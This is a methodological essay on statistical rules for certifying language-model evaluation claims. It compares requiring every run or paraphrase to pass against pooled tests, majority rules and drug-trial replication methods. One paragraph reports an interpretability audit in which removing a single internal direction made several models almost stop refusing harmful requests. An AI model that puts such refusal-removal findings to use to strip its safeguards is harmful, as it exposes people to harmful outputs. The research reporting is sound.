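Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that evaluators don't need to check automatically generated paraphrases by hand. That may be fine for the measures they propose, such as the average over a large set of paraphrases, but it is bad advice for a strict-minimum rule. If one of ten paraphrases scores 20 points lower because its meaning changed, the average falls by 2 points, but the minimum can fall by 20.

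An invalid paraphrase usually causes the evaluator to reject a true claim. Suppose the claim is that a model refuses a harmful request, and a careless rewording removes the harmful part. The model rightly answers, and the evaluator counts this as a failure to refuse. Adding an invalid paraphrase to a valid list can never cause a false positive, because it only adds another condition the model must meet. But replacing a valid paraphrase with an invalid one can cause a false positive if the model would have failed the valid one.

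Paraphrases can be invalid even in formal mathematics, where validity ought to be easier to check. Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics whose proofs the program Lean has verified. That guarantee covers only the standard statements. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and they checked them with a mixture of computer algebra, fixed templates and expert review. An audit still found errors in 7 of 15 paraphrases from one family, which reworded logical connectives such as "if and only if".

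In those seven, GPT-4o had turned a statement that holds in one direction into an if-and-only-if statement. For example, a number that divides two others also divides their sum, but the reverse is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The benchmark marked models wrong for correctly rejecting these paraphrases. Removing the seven reduced the failure rate for this family from 22.2% to about 11%.

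Thomas and Thomas propose an inexpensive way to find such mistakes. They flag a paraphrase when at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, pass the standard version but fail the paraphrase. On MathCheck, another group's published mathematics benchmark, this flagged 4 wrong paraphrases in 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models, because it had matched the benchmark's answer key on the faulty questions and the other models had not.

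The method misses a faulty paraphrase if the expected answer happens to remain correct. It is also risky under a strict-minimum rule because it would flag a valid wording that confuses most models, and the rule is meant to find such wordings. An evaluator who deletes flagged paraphrases without checking their meaning may delete evidence that the claim is false.

### How low scores fall under the worst wording

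Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured worst cases directly, although on models that are now old. They used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each query in a collection of varied user requests, then reviewed and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a score of 50 meant that the two were equally good. These are the results for Llama-2-70B-chat:

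| Wordings per query | Average worst score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 52.2 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues took the lowest score for each query and then averaged across queries. The 9.4 is the score the model would get if every user happened to choose the worst of the eleven wordings for their own request, which is a much harsher test than writing all the queries in one bad style. They stopped at eleven wordings because the changes had become small, but the eleventh still lowered the worst score by about half a point. They report no error bars. Some of the drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall as more scores are added.

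In one of their examples, a paraphrase lowered the score of the smaller Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.99 out of 1 to 0.0005. The original prompt asked the model to judge from an email's subject, "Dermatologists don't like her!", whether the email was spam. The paraphrase asked it to examine the "email topic", and the model answered that the email was not spam. It is debatable whether an email's topic is the same as its subject line, so even paraphrases that people have reviewed can be disputed.

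Evaluators can't easily predict which wordings will fail. The three Llama models that Cao and colleagues tested had the same worst wording for only 2% of queries, and there was almost no overlap across all seven models. When Llama-2-70B-chat chose between its own best and worst wordings, it picked the better one 59% of the time, not much more than chance. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Wordings known to lower one model's performance are therefore a poor test of another model.

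Which model scores higher can also depend on the wording. For 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. One model may still beat another under every wording, but a win under one wording is weak evidence of that.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten newer open models with between 1 and 7.6 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under several prompt variants. The table gives the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four of the variants. The medians are calculated from the paper's figures for individual models.

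| Benchmark | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.8 points | 28.3 | 91.6 |
| MNLI (logical relation between sentences) | 0.8 | 18.9 | 53.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 23.6 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 4.6 | 9.8 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) | 1.4 | 10.8 | 26.0 |

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a gap of 8.4 points, while Mistral-7B had a gap of 50 points. But these variants go beyond rewording, since one adds three worked examples and another leaves out the instruction. The gaps are therefore larger than an evaluator should expect from paraphrases alone.

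Some of these gaps may not reflect the models' abilities at all. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has the largest gap on every benchmark, including 91.6 points on SST-2. Its worst accuracy on SST-2 is therefore at most 8.4%, although guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%. An unreadable answer format is a more likely explanation than a failure to recognise sentiment.

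Karmakar and Chatterjee demonstrated this kind of error with a fifth variant, which asked the models to reason step by step before answering. They excluded it when calculating the gaps. On ARC-Challenge, the average accuracy of five models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because the scoring program looked for the answer at the start of the text and found words such as "Let" and "First". Searching the same texts for the stated answer raised accuracy to 75.5%, and having the models choose a letter after their reasoning raised it to 80.8%. Under a strict-minimum rule with the original scorer, all five models would have failed at any threshold above 20%. Evaluators should read the failed answers before attributing a low score on one wording to the model.

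*FormInv*, which includes larger models, shows another way to misread an all-must-pass score. DeepSeek V3 was right on 96.4% of the individual statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 86.0%, but they got every wording right for 82% and 50% of theorems. The gap widens mostly because each additional paraphrase is another chance to fail. With about six paraphrases per theorem and independent errors, the two accuracies would give about 80% (0.964⁶) and 40% (0.86⁶).

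To compare the models more fairly, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the standard wording, and excluded the paraphrases that their audit had flagged. At least one rewording still led DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer on 4.7% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9%. Most of the other models had rates too close together to rank with so few theorems.

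## How many true claims does the strict minimum reject, and what does it cost in runs?

Requiring every run to pass reduces false positives, but it also rejects more true claims, because the pass probabilities multiply. If a true claim passes each independent run with probability 80%, it passes all three of three runs only 51% of the time (0.8³) and all five of five runs only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Going from one run to five therefore raises the share of true claims rejected from one in five to two in three. For k runs to keep 80% power overall, each run needs a power of 0.8^(1/k).

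| Runs that must all pass | Overall power if each run has 80% | Power each run needs for 80% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 51% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% |

Raising the power of each run takes more items. With a confidence-bound threshold at the 5% level, a run has 80% power when the true average is about 2.49 standard errors above the threshold, and 95.6% power when it is about 3.35 above. The model's true average doesn't change, so the evaluator has to shrink the standard error by about a quarter, which takes 1.8 times as many items. Five runs of that length use nine times as many items as the original single run. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a Python library that calculates the power a given number of items provides for detecting a gap between two models. Such planning tools can mislead an evaluator who plans to require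 five passes, because the usual target is 80% power and each run should have 95.6%.

Medical researchers face the same loss when a drug must improve every one of several outcomes, known as co-primary endpoints. According to *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, requiring two independent endpoints reduces power from 80% to 64%. Adding participants can restore it. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* reports that a trial needs 64 participants per group with one endpoint and 83 with two to detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power. The FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts this trade-off where an effect on every endpoint is critically important, according to its guidance summary, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*.

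The strict minimum rejects fewer true claims when runs are correlated. If five runs share half their variance and each has 80% power, all five pass about 51% of the time, compared with 33% if they were independent. But the correlation also makes false claims more likely to pass.

Low power also makes a failed certificate weak evidence against the claim. If a claim is as likely to be true as false before testing, it still has about a 40% chance of being true after failing a five-run rule with 33% power. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent a choice before making it, requires four contrasts to hold at once in one of its tests. For a later experiment, the researchers estimated that even 600 groups of related examples would give power of only about 0.35. They decided not to run it because readers could have mistaken a negative result for a general refutation.

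### A pooled test on the same five runs

Re-rolls share one true average, so a pooled test can replace the strict minimum. A fair comparison requires both methods to have the same false-positive rate. If five independent runs must all clear a bare threshold, a model exactly at the threshold passes 3.1% of the time. The mean of the five runs has a standard error 1/√5, or 0.45, times that of a single run. A pooled test with the same 3.1% rate therefore certifies the model if the mean is at least 0.83 single-run standard errors above the threshold.

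| True margin above the threshold, in standard errors of one run | Strict minimum certifies | Pooled test certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false claim) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 23% |
| 1 | 42% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 93% |
| 2 | 89% | 99.6% |

For 80% power, the strict minimum needs a margin of 1.71 standard errors and the pooled test needs 1.21. The number of items required grows with the square of this margin, so the strict minimum needs about twice as many items per run as the pooled test.

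The pooled test does better because it uses every score, while the strict minimum uses only the lowest. With a threshold of 80, five scores of 80 pass the strict minimum, but four scores of 90 and one of 79 fail. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) explains that when two drug trials have the same size and the same true effect, the sum of their test statistics contains all the information about the effect, so a test based on the sum is optimal.

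Drug regulators usually require two trials that are each significant at a one-sided 2.5% level. Held (2019), in *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings*, simulated this rule and a pooled test with the same overall false-positive rate of 0.0625%. When each trial had 80% power, 64% of effective drugs passed the two-trials rule and 77% passed the pooled test. At 90% power per trial, 81% and 91% passed. The two-trials rule can also reject stronger evidence of an effect than it accepts. For example, two trials with p-values of 0.026 and 0.001 fail, while two trials with p-values of 0.024 each pass.

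The 65% in the table assumes that the evaluator already knows how noisy a run is. An evaluator who has to estimate the noise from the same five runs must use Student's t distribution, and the pooled test's power at a margin of one standard error then drops to about 46%, only slightly above the strict minimum's 42%. The strict minimum with a bare threshold needs no estimate of the noise, which is an advantage when there are only a few runs and no earlier measurements.

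The gap between the strict minimum and a pooled test is also smaller when runs share items, because each extra run then adds little new information for the strict minimum to discard. If half the variance comes from the choice of items and the claim is about new tasks, the strict minimum's false-positive rate is 16.7%. At a margin of one standard error, it certifies about 59% of true claims, compared with about 63% for a pooled test with the same false-positive rate.

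*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that a pooled test that counts repeated answers to one question as separate questions can produce an arbitrarily small p-value. Suppose two models never change their answers and differ on five questions, with the first model right on four and the second right on one. The one-sided p-value is 0.19. If each model is run ten times and the test counts every run separately, the counts become 40 and 10, and the p-value falls to about 0.00001 with no new evidence. The evaluator should average the runs for each question before testing across questions.

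Adding runs makes a true improvement easier to detect with a conventional test on averages, but harder to certify under the strict minimum. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a conventional test needs nine runs of each coding agent to detect a true 2-point improvement with 80% power, or 15 with 95%. If an evaluator instead pairs up the runs and requires the better agent to win every pair, that agent passes about 39% of the time with five pairs and about 18% with nine. The false-positive rate also falls, from 3.1% to 0.2%.

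Under the strict minimum, overall power can't exceed that of the weakest run. If one run out of five is short and has 60% power, the overall power is at most 60%, however long the others are. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) shows that, similarly, when a scientific replication requires both studies to succeed, power can't exceed that of the original study, however large the replication is. Pooling the two studies can bring power close to 100% even when the original had only 40%, but it is also considerably more likely to declare success when the replication has no real effect behind it.

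That risk doesn't apply to re-rolls, but it rules out simple pooling for a claim about every paraphrase. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) uses both separate tests and pooled counts to check predicted upper limits on how often a model forgets a fact during further training. It tests each of 64 facts over 32 runs and corrects for the number of facts. If the predicted limit is 5%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a violation only when the true rate is at least 30.4%. The evidence about smaller violations comes from the pooled counts, which the paper treats as descriptive because facts forgotten in the same run are not independent.

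### The minimum falls as runs are added

Some evaluators report the lowest score itself as a cautious estimate of performance, but that score tends to fall as runs are added. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected lowest score is 1.16 standard deviations below the true average with five runs and 1.54 below with ten. The table assumes independent runs, a true average of 85 and a standard deviation of 2 points.

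| Runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that every run reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 83.3 | 98.1% |
| 5 | 82.7 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 81.9 | 94.0% |
| 20 | 81.3 | 88.3% |
| 100 | 80.0 | 53.6% |

Minimum scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. A model with a true average of 84 and three runs has an expected minimum of 82.3, while one with a true average of 85 and ten runs has an expected minimum of 81.9, so a leaderboard of minimum scores would tend to rank the worse model first.

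The strict minimum penalises thorough testing. A developer who runs the model 100 times knows its average to within a fraction of a point, yet has a 46% chance of seeing at least one score below 80, compared with 0.6% for a developer who runs it once. If developers choose the number of runs, the rule gives them a reason to do as few as possible.

Fixing the number of runs in advance removes the incentive. If some developers have already done more, the evaluator can still compare everyone on the same number of runs without discarding data. For example, ten runs contain 252 possible sets of five, and averaging the lowest score from each set estimates the expected minimum of five runs. A plain average of the scores doesn't need this adjustment, because extra runs make it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

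The drift matters less if the claim is that the model never scores below 80, because the developer who did 100 runs has then found real failures that the developer who did one run missed. For that claim, a minimum from five runs is too lenient, since it is usually higher than the lowest score the model will produce in long use.

### Stopping at the first failure

Under a strict-minimum rule, one failure settles the verdict, so the evaluator can cancel the remaining runs. The second run takes place only if the first passes, which has probability q, the third only if the first two pass, which has probability q², and so on. The average number of runs is therefore 1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1), which equals (1 − q^k)/(1 − q). For a rule that requires five passes:

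| Chance of passing each run | Average number of runs | Chance of certification |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.00003% |
| 16% | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1.94 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 3.36 | 33% |
| 95.6% | 4.58 | 80% |

Weak candidates usually fail within a few runs, so most of the runs go to candidates with a good chance of passing. Stopping at the first failure changes neither the false-positive rate nor the power, because the cancelled runs could not have reversed the verdict. A pooled test can also stop early, but if it can stop for success, the evaluator must set stricter thresholds to account for checking the data repeatedly.

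Held simulated a rule that allows up to three drug trials and can end the project as soon as one result is unconvincing. When the trials had low power, projects needed between one and two trials on average. Success always required all three, so stopping early saved no trials for strong candidates.

If most candidates are weak, stopping at the first failure can save enough runs to outweigh the strict minimum's statistical inefficiency. Suppose 20% of claims are true and pass each run 80% of the time, while the rest are false and pass 5% of the time. A three-run rule that stops at the first failure uses an average of 2.44 runs per true claim and 1.05 per false one, or 1.33 overall. It certifies 51% of true claims. A single test of every claim, 1.33 times as long as one run and with the same false-positive rate, would certify only about 21%. But if every claim gets three full runs, a pooled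 test on those runs with the same false-positive rate certifies about 74% of true claims, while the strict minimum still certifies 51%.

Early stopping saves runs only if the evaluator does them one after another. An agent evaluation can take hours or days, so many evaluators start all the runs at once instead. A series that stops early also always ends on a failure, so the average of its scores underestimates the model's true average.

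The saving matters when runs are expensive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models can improve the software that connects them to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. A single evaluation of every saved version of that software cost $16,130, and evaluating each version ten times would have added about $145,000. The extra runs might also have added little precision. With 27 series of revisions, the smallest average change the comparison could detect with 80% power was about 6.7 points. If the run-to-run noise measured for one version applied to all of them, unlimited repeats would have lowered this only to about 5.9 points. The series differed so much from one another that adding more series would have helped more than repeating evaluations.

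### Claims close to the threshold

The number of items needed rises steeply as a model's true average approaches the threshold. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the gap between the average and the threshold requires four times as many items. The table gives the items needed in each of five runs for 80% power, with fresh items in every run, a threshold of 80 and a false-positive rate of 3.1%.

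| True average | Strict minimum | Pooled test with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 150 | 75 |
| 82.5 | 675 | 340 |
| 81 | 4,500 | 2,250 |

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this inverse-square relationship on claims about how neural networks compute. One group of claims concerned attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads determines a model's answer to a certain kind of question. To test a set of heads, the researchers gave the model one prompt but replaced those heads' outputs with the ones they had produced for a second prompt, which had a different answer. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. The claim was true if, for at least one set of the stated size, the intervention succeeded more often than a threshold,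 such as 90% of the time.

The sequential test repeats the intervention on new prompts until the evidence is strong enough, and it limits the false-positive rate, α, to 5% for each claim. In theory, the average number of interventions must be at least log(1/α) divided by the information that one intervention provides against the closest case in which the claim is false. For one set of heads and a threshold of 90%, this minimum is about 290 interventions if the true success rate is 94%, 1,260 if it is 92% and 5,200 if it is 91%. In experiments on small recurrent networks and GPT-2 models, where the true rates were known, the test needed 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum, and the number of interventions grew with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold.

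Before collecting the evidence, they then registered claims about seven newer language models and predicted how many interventions each test would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims about attention heads that they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, which is good evidence that a short pilot study can predict how many interventions certification will need. But the 220 out of 223 is not an estimate of power for claims in general, because a pilot had already suggested that the registered claims were true, and they ran only the tests whose predicted number of interventions was within their limit. That limit excluded many of the claims closest to the threshold.

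A claim can be certified with few queries when the result is far from the threshold. In a separate audit of how models refuse harmful requests, 120 to 200 queries were enough in each of five models to certify that removing one direction from the model's internal activity makes it refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4%.

He and colleagues also tested claims with the same logical form as the strict minimum. To show that no pair of heads is sufficient, they had to show that every pair falls short of the threshold. As in Berger's fabric example, this required no correction for the number of tests, but they still needed evidence on every pair. Covering the 56,280 to 165,600 pairs in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, about two per pair. Most pairs evidently fell so far short that a couple of failures were enough to rule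 them out.

Without such a test, accepting a borderline claim takes few runs but is unreliable. When He and colleagues judged claims directly from the observed success rates on 100 prompts, which amounts to a bare threshold, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts.

### A holdout check in an audit of model errors

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measures both sides of the trade-off for a two-stage rule. Its procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of questions, such as long inputs, that are associated with unusually many errors by a language model. In the first stage, JANUS compares the error rates on questions with and without each property, then repeats the comparison with the yes/no labels for the properties shuffled among the questions. These shuffled labels, called decoys, show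 how large a difference can arise by chance, and JANUS uses them to set a threshold. In the second stage, a property that passed the threshold must show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on a separate set of questions, the holdout.

The test for false positives used the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, shuffled so that no property had any real connection with them. Any pattern an audit reported was therefore false, and the table gives the share of simulated audits that reported at least one.

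| Audit | After the first stage | After the holdout check |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled document questions | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The holdout check removed 63% to 74% of the false reports. A second test at the 5% level would have removed far more, but this check has no significance level. With 80 holdout questions split evenly into two groups, the difference in error rates has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 10-point difference often appears by chance.

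JANUS rarely confirmed moderate patterns in simulations. When a property raised the error rate by 10 points, JANUS confirmed it in 3.3% of simulations for the controlled audit, 3.7% for MuSiQue and 1.5% for LongBench v2. It reached 80% power only when the difference was about 36 or 37 points for the controlled audit and MuSiQue, and 46 or 47 for LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed no patterns in the actual MuSiQue and LongBench v2 results, but Repantis and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't rule out moderate ones.

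This low power comes mainly from the first stage rather than the double requirement. At a true difference of 36 points, a holdout set of 80 questions would pass the check about 99% of the time, so almost all the misses come from the first stage, which also has only 80 questions. At a true difference of 10 points, the holdout check does remove about half the power, because the observed difference falls below the required 10 points about half the time. More questions would fix the first stage but would not change that failure rate.

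### Weighing false positives against missed truths

Whether the lost power is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how many of the claims are true. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true. Each run passes a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, and the runs are independent.

| Runs that must all pass | False claims certified | True claims rejected | Extra run reduces total cost if a false positive costs more than |
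|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 0.84 missed truths |
| 3 | 0.1 | 97.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 118.1 | 216 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 134.5 | 3,450 |

Compared with a single run, the three-run rule prevents 39.9 false positives and rejects 57.6 more true claims. Ignoring the extra runs, the three-run rule is better if a false positive is more than 57.6/39.9, or about 1.4, times as harmful as rejecting a true claim. Wrongly accepting a claim that a system is safe to release easily meets that condition.

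But comparing the three-run rule with a single run overstates the benefit of the third run, since two runs already prevent 38 of the 40 false positives. The third run prevents only 1.9 more and rejects another 25.6 true claims, so it is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least 13.5 times as bad as rejecting a true claim. An evaluator who considers it five times as bad should stop at two runs.

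The break-even point also depends on the share of true claims, because a higher share means more true claims to reject wrongly and fewer false ones to catch. If half the claims are true, the three-run rule beats a single run only when a false positive is more than about 5.8 times as bad as a missed truth. If only 5% are true, that threshold falls to about 0.3 times.

The 5% rate assumes that every false claim is exactly at the threshold. If the false claims are half a standard error below it, a single run certifies only about 13 of the 800, and the three-run rule is better only if the cost ratio is above about 4.5. Correlation between runs would also change these figures.

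The harm from rejecting a true claim depends on what happens next. If the developer can fix a small problem and submit a new version a week later, rejecting a good model does little harm. If the rejection ends a research project or keeps a useful safety measure out of service, it may do as much harm as a false positive, and a three-run rule that rejects almost half of all true claims is hard to justify.

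## When is a majority, an m-of-k rule or a pooled test better?

If requiring all three runs to pass rejects half of all true claims, an evaluator can allow one run to fail. If the runs are independent and each passes with probability q, the chance that at least m of k pass is the sum of C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k−j) for j from m to k, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs pass. For two of three, the sum is 3q²(1 − q) + q³. In the table, each run passes a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, and the pooled tests use the same three runs.

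| Rule | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 14.3% | 99% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 90% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 51% |
| Pooled test | 0.7% | 97% |
| Pooled test | 0.0125% | 74% |

Most of the two-of-three rule's gain in power over the strict minimum comes from its false-positive rate, which is 58 times as high. If the evaluator loosens each run's test to about the 19% level, the strict minimum also has an overall false-positive rate of 0.7%, and certifies 85% of true claims against 90% for two of three. If the evaluator instead tightens the two-of-three rule to match the strict minimum's original rate of 0.0125%, its power drops to about 50%, slightly below the strict minimum's 51%. The pooled test has more power than both rules at either rate.

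The pooled test is better because an m-of-k rule depends only on the m-th highest score. For example, a majority-of-five rule passes exactly when the median score passes. If the noise is normally distributed, the median of five runs is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 runs.

The choice of m matters even more with a bare threshold. The next table covers five runs and gives distances in standard errors of a single run.

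| Rule | At the threshold, independent runs | At the threshold, half the variance shared | One standard error below | One standard error above (true claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 33% | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 0.01% | 42% |

The last two columns assume independent runs. A majority of bare thresholds gives no protection against a model exactly at the threshold, however many runs there are. It does help against clearly weaker models. A single run would pass a model one standard error below the threshold 16% of the time, and a majority would pass it less often. When the runs share half their variance, a model at the threshold is equally likely to pass any number of the five runs, from zero to five, so each extra pass required lowers its chance of meeting the rule by only about 17 percentage points.

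If each run yields a pass or a fail but no score, the number of passes contains all the information the results provide about the runs' shared pass rate. An m-of-k rule is then a pooled test.

### One bad run among good ones

Suppose five runs score 95, 95, 95, 95 and 60, and the pass mark is 80. The model passes on its mean of 88 and under a four-of-five rule, but fails under the strict minimum. The best argument for requiring every run to pass is that a good average doesn't help the user who gets the fifth run. Unlike a pooled test, the strict minimum also needs no assumptions about the noise.

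The verdict here depends on those assumptions. If the evaluator uses the standard deviation of 2.3 points from earlier re-rolls, the pooled lower bound is about 86 and the model passes. If the evaluator estimates the noise from these five runs, the standard deviation is 15.7, the bound falls to about 73, and the model fails, but only because one bad score makes the average very uncertain.

But if the runs differ only by chance, the strict minimum loses statistical power without any benefit, and the evaluator can check for bad runs separately. With normally distributed noise, the gap between the best and worst of five runs exceeds 3.86 standard deviations only 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2.3 points per run, the evaluator would investigate any gap above 8.9 points. The gap of 35 points is far above that threshold, while the gap of 6 in the earlier example (84, 82, 79, 83 and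 85) is below it.

The evaluator can require both the pooled test and this check. The extra condition can't raise the false-positive rate, and it reduces power only slightly because the mean and the range of normally distributed scores are independent. For a model one standard error above the threshold, power drops from 65% to about 62%, still far above the 42% under the strict minimum. The evaluator also needs a rule for what happens after a failed check, because discarding low runs but never suspiciously high ones is a form of retrying.

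Some bad runs have nothing to do with the model. If a server failure turns one of five scores into a zero, the runs might give 84, 82, 0, 83 and 85. The model then fails on its mean of 66.8, although four of the five runs still pass. An m-of-k rule is useful when such failures are common and hard to identify. Its weakness is that it treats a real score of 60 the same way as the zero caused by the server.

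### The two-trials rule in drug approval

Statisticians have studied this trade-off most thoroughly for drug approval. The two-trials rule requires both trials to be significant at the 2.5% level. Its overall false-positive rate, which applies when the drug has no effect in either trial, is 0.0625%. Its partial false-positive rate, which applies when the drug has an effect in only one trial, perhaps because the other enrolled different patients, can't exceed 2.5%. In simulations by Held, the partial rate was 2.2% when the trial with a real effect had 90% power.

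A pooled test with the same overall rate doesn't limit the partial rate, because one very strong trial can outweigh a failed one. Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values, has the same defect. In an example from Held's earlier paper, it accepts a drug with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.5, although the second trial gives no evidence of an effect. It rejects a drug with p-values of 0.01 in both trials.

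Held examines methods between these extremes. Edgington's method adds the two p-values and accepts the drug if the sum is at most 0.035. If the drug does nothing, the two p-values are a random point in a square with sides of length 1, and the points whose sum is at most b form a triangle of area b²/2. Setting that area to 0.000625 gives the limit, b ≈ 0.035. A p-value of 0.03 in one trial is therefore acceptable if the other is below 0.005, but a p-value of 0.04 never is.

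The harmonic mean χ² test first converts each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the estimated effect exceeds zero. If all n trials have effects in the right direction, it then divides n² by the sum of 1/z². A z-score near zero in one trial makes the sum very large and the result very small, however strong the other trials are. With two trials, the result must reach 9.14, which can't happen if either p-value is above 0.065 and always happens if both are below 0.016.

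| Method | Highest possible partial rate | Power when each trial has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-trials rule | 2.5% | 81% |
| Edgington | 3.5% | 84% |
| Harmonic mean χ² | 6.5% | 87% |
| Pooled test | 100% | 91% |

All four methods have an overall rate of 0.0625%, so the table shows how much the partial rate rises with extra power. Held tentatively recommends Edgington's method, which is easy to explain and raises the partial rate only slightly.

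Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held (2023), in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value*, develop another intermediate method for an original study and its replication. They object that two separate cut-offs give no credit for a near miss. A large psychology project replicated four studies whose original two-sided p-values lay between 0.0508 and 0.0567. Under the two-trials rule, even the strongest replication result could not have made any of the four a success. The FDA is more flexible in practice. Held cites a review of 210 new drugs approved between 2018 and 2021, which found 21 approvals involving pivotal trials that had missed their endpoints. He takes this as a sign that regulators already accept some increase in the partial rate.

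With three trials, an evaluator can also use a two-of-three rule. To keep the overall rate at 0.0625%, each trial then has to meet the 1.45% level, compared with 8.5% if all three must pass. Held's simulations give:

| Method | Power, all three trials at 90% | False success if one of the three has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three, each p at most 0.085 | 73% | 6.9% |
| Two of three, each p at most 0.0145 | 76% | 46.8% |
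| Edgington, sum at most 0.16 | 81% | 11.1% |
| Harmonic mean χ² | 82% | 11.1% |

The two-of-three rule has only 3 points more power than the strict rule because it tests each trial at a stricter level (p < 0.0145). It can also give odd verdicts. Three trials with p-values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.001 fail because only one meets that level, while three with p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.20 pass.

Simple counting looks worse when there are more trials. Held's motivating case is Carvedilol, a heart-failure drug with five trials whose one-sided p-values for mortality were 0.00025, 0.0245, 0.128, 0.1305 and 0.2575. The first two are significant at the 2.5% level. A rule that required any two significant results would ignore the other three trials, while requiring all five would reject a drug whose estimated effect was favourable in every trial. The harmonic mean χ² test gives a combined p-value of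 about 0.0005, just below the 0.000625 limit.

The partial rate matters most for paraphrases, judges and training seeds, because these can truly differ from one another. It is meaningless for re-rolls of one prompt. For re-rolls, the pooled test is the best of these methods if its noise model is right.

### Claims that are true in at least m of k cases

The 46.8% in the last table counts as error only if the claim is that the drug works in all three trials. In that simulation the drug worked in two, so the claim that it works in at least two of three was true. Statisticians use the term "partial conjunction" for a claim that something holds in at least m of k cases. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) credits the testing problem to Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller. When m = k, the effect must hold in every case, which is the claim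 an intersection-union test addresses, and when m = 1 it need only hold in one. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) calls the values of m in between a natural compromise, and uses them to estimate on how many datasets one algorithm really beats another.

An m-of-k rule can test a partial conjunction, but each test needs a stricter significance level than usual. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model averages above 80 under at least two of three wordings. The worst case for false certification has one wording far above 80 and two exactly at 80. The first wording almost always passes, so the rule wrongly certifies the model if either of the others passes by chance. With independent 5% tests, that happens 9.75% of the time. The 0.7% in the first table is correct only for re-rolls, where all three runs have the same true average.

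In general, the hardest false case leaves k − m + 1 wordings at the threshold, and any one of them can produce a false positive. Testing each wording at level α/(k − m + 1) keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below α, even if the results are correlated. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply the m-th smallest p-value by k − m + 1 and compare the result with α. When m = k, the multiplier is 1, so the strict minimum needs no correction.

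This product meets the two conditions that *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) sets for a combined p-value. When the claim is false, the combined p-value must be at or below any level t with probability at most t. It must also never decrease when one of the separate p-values increases.

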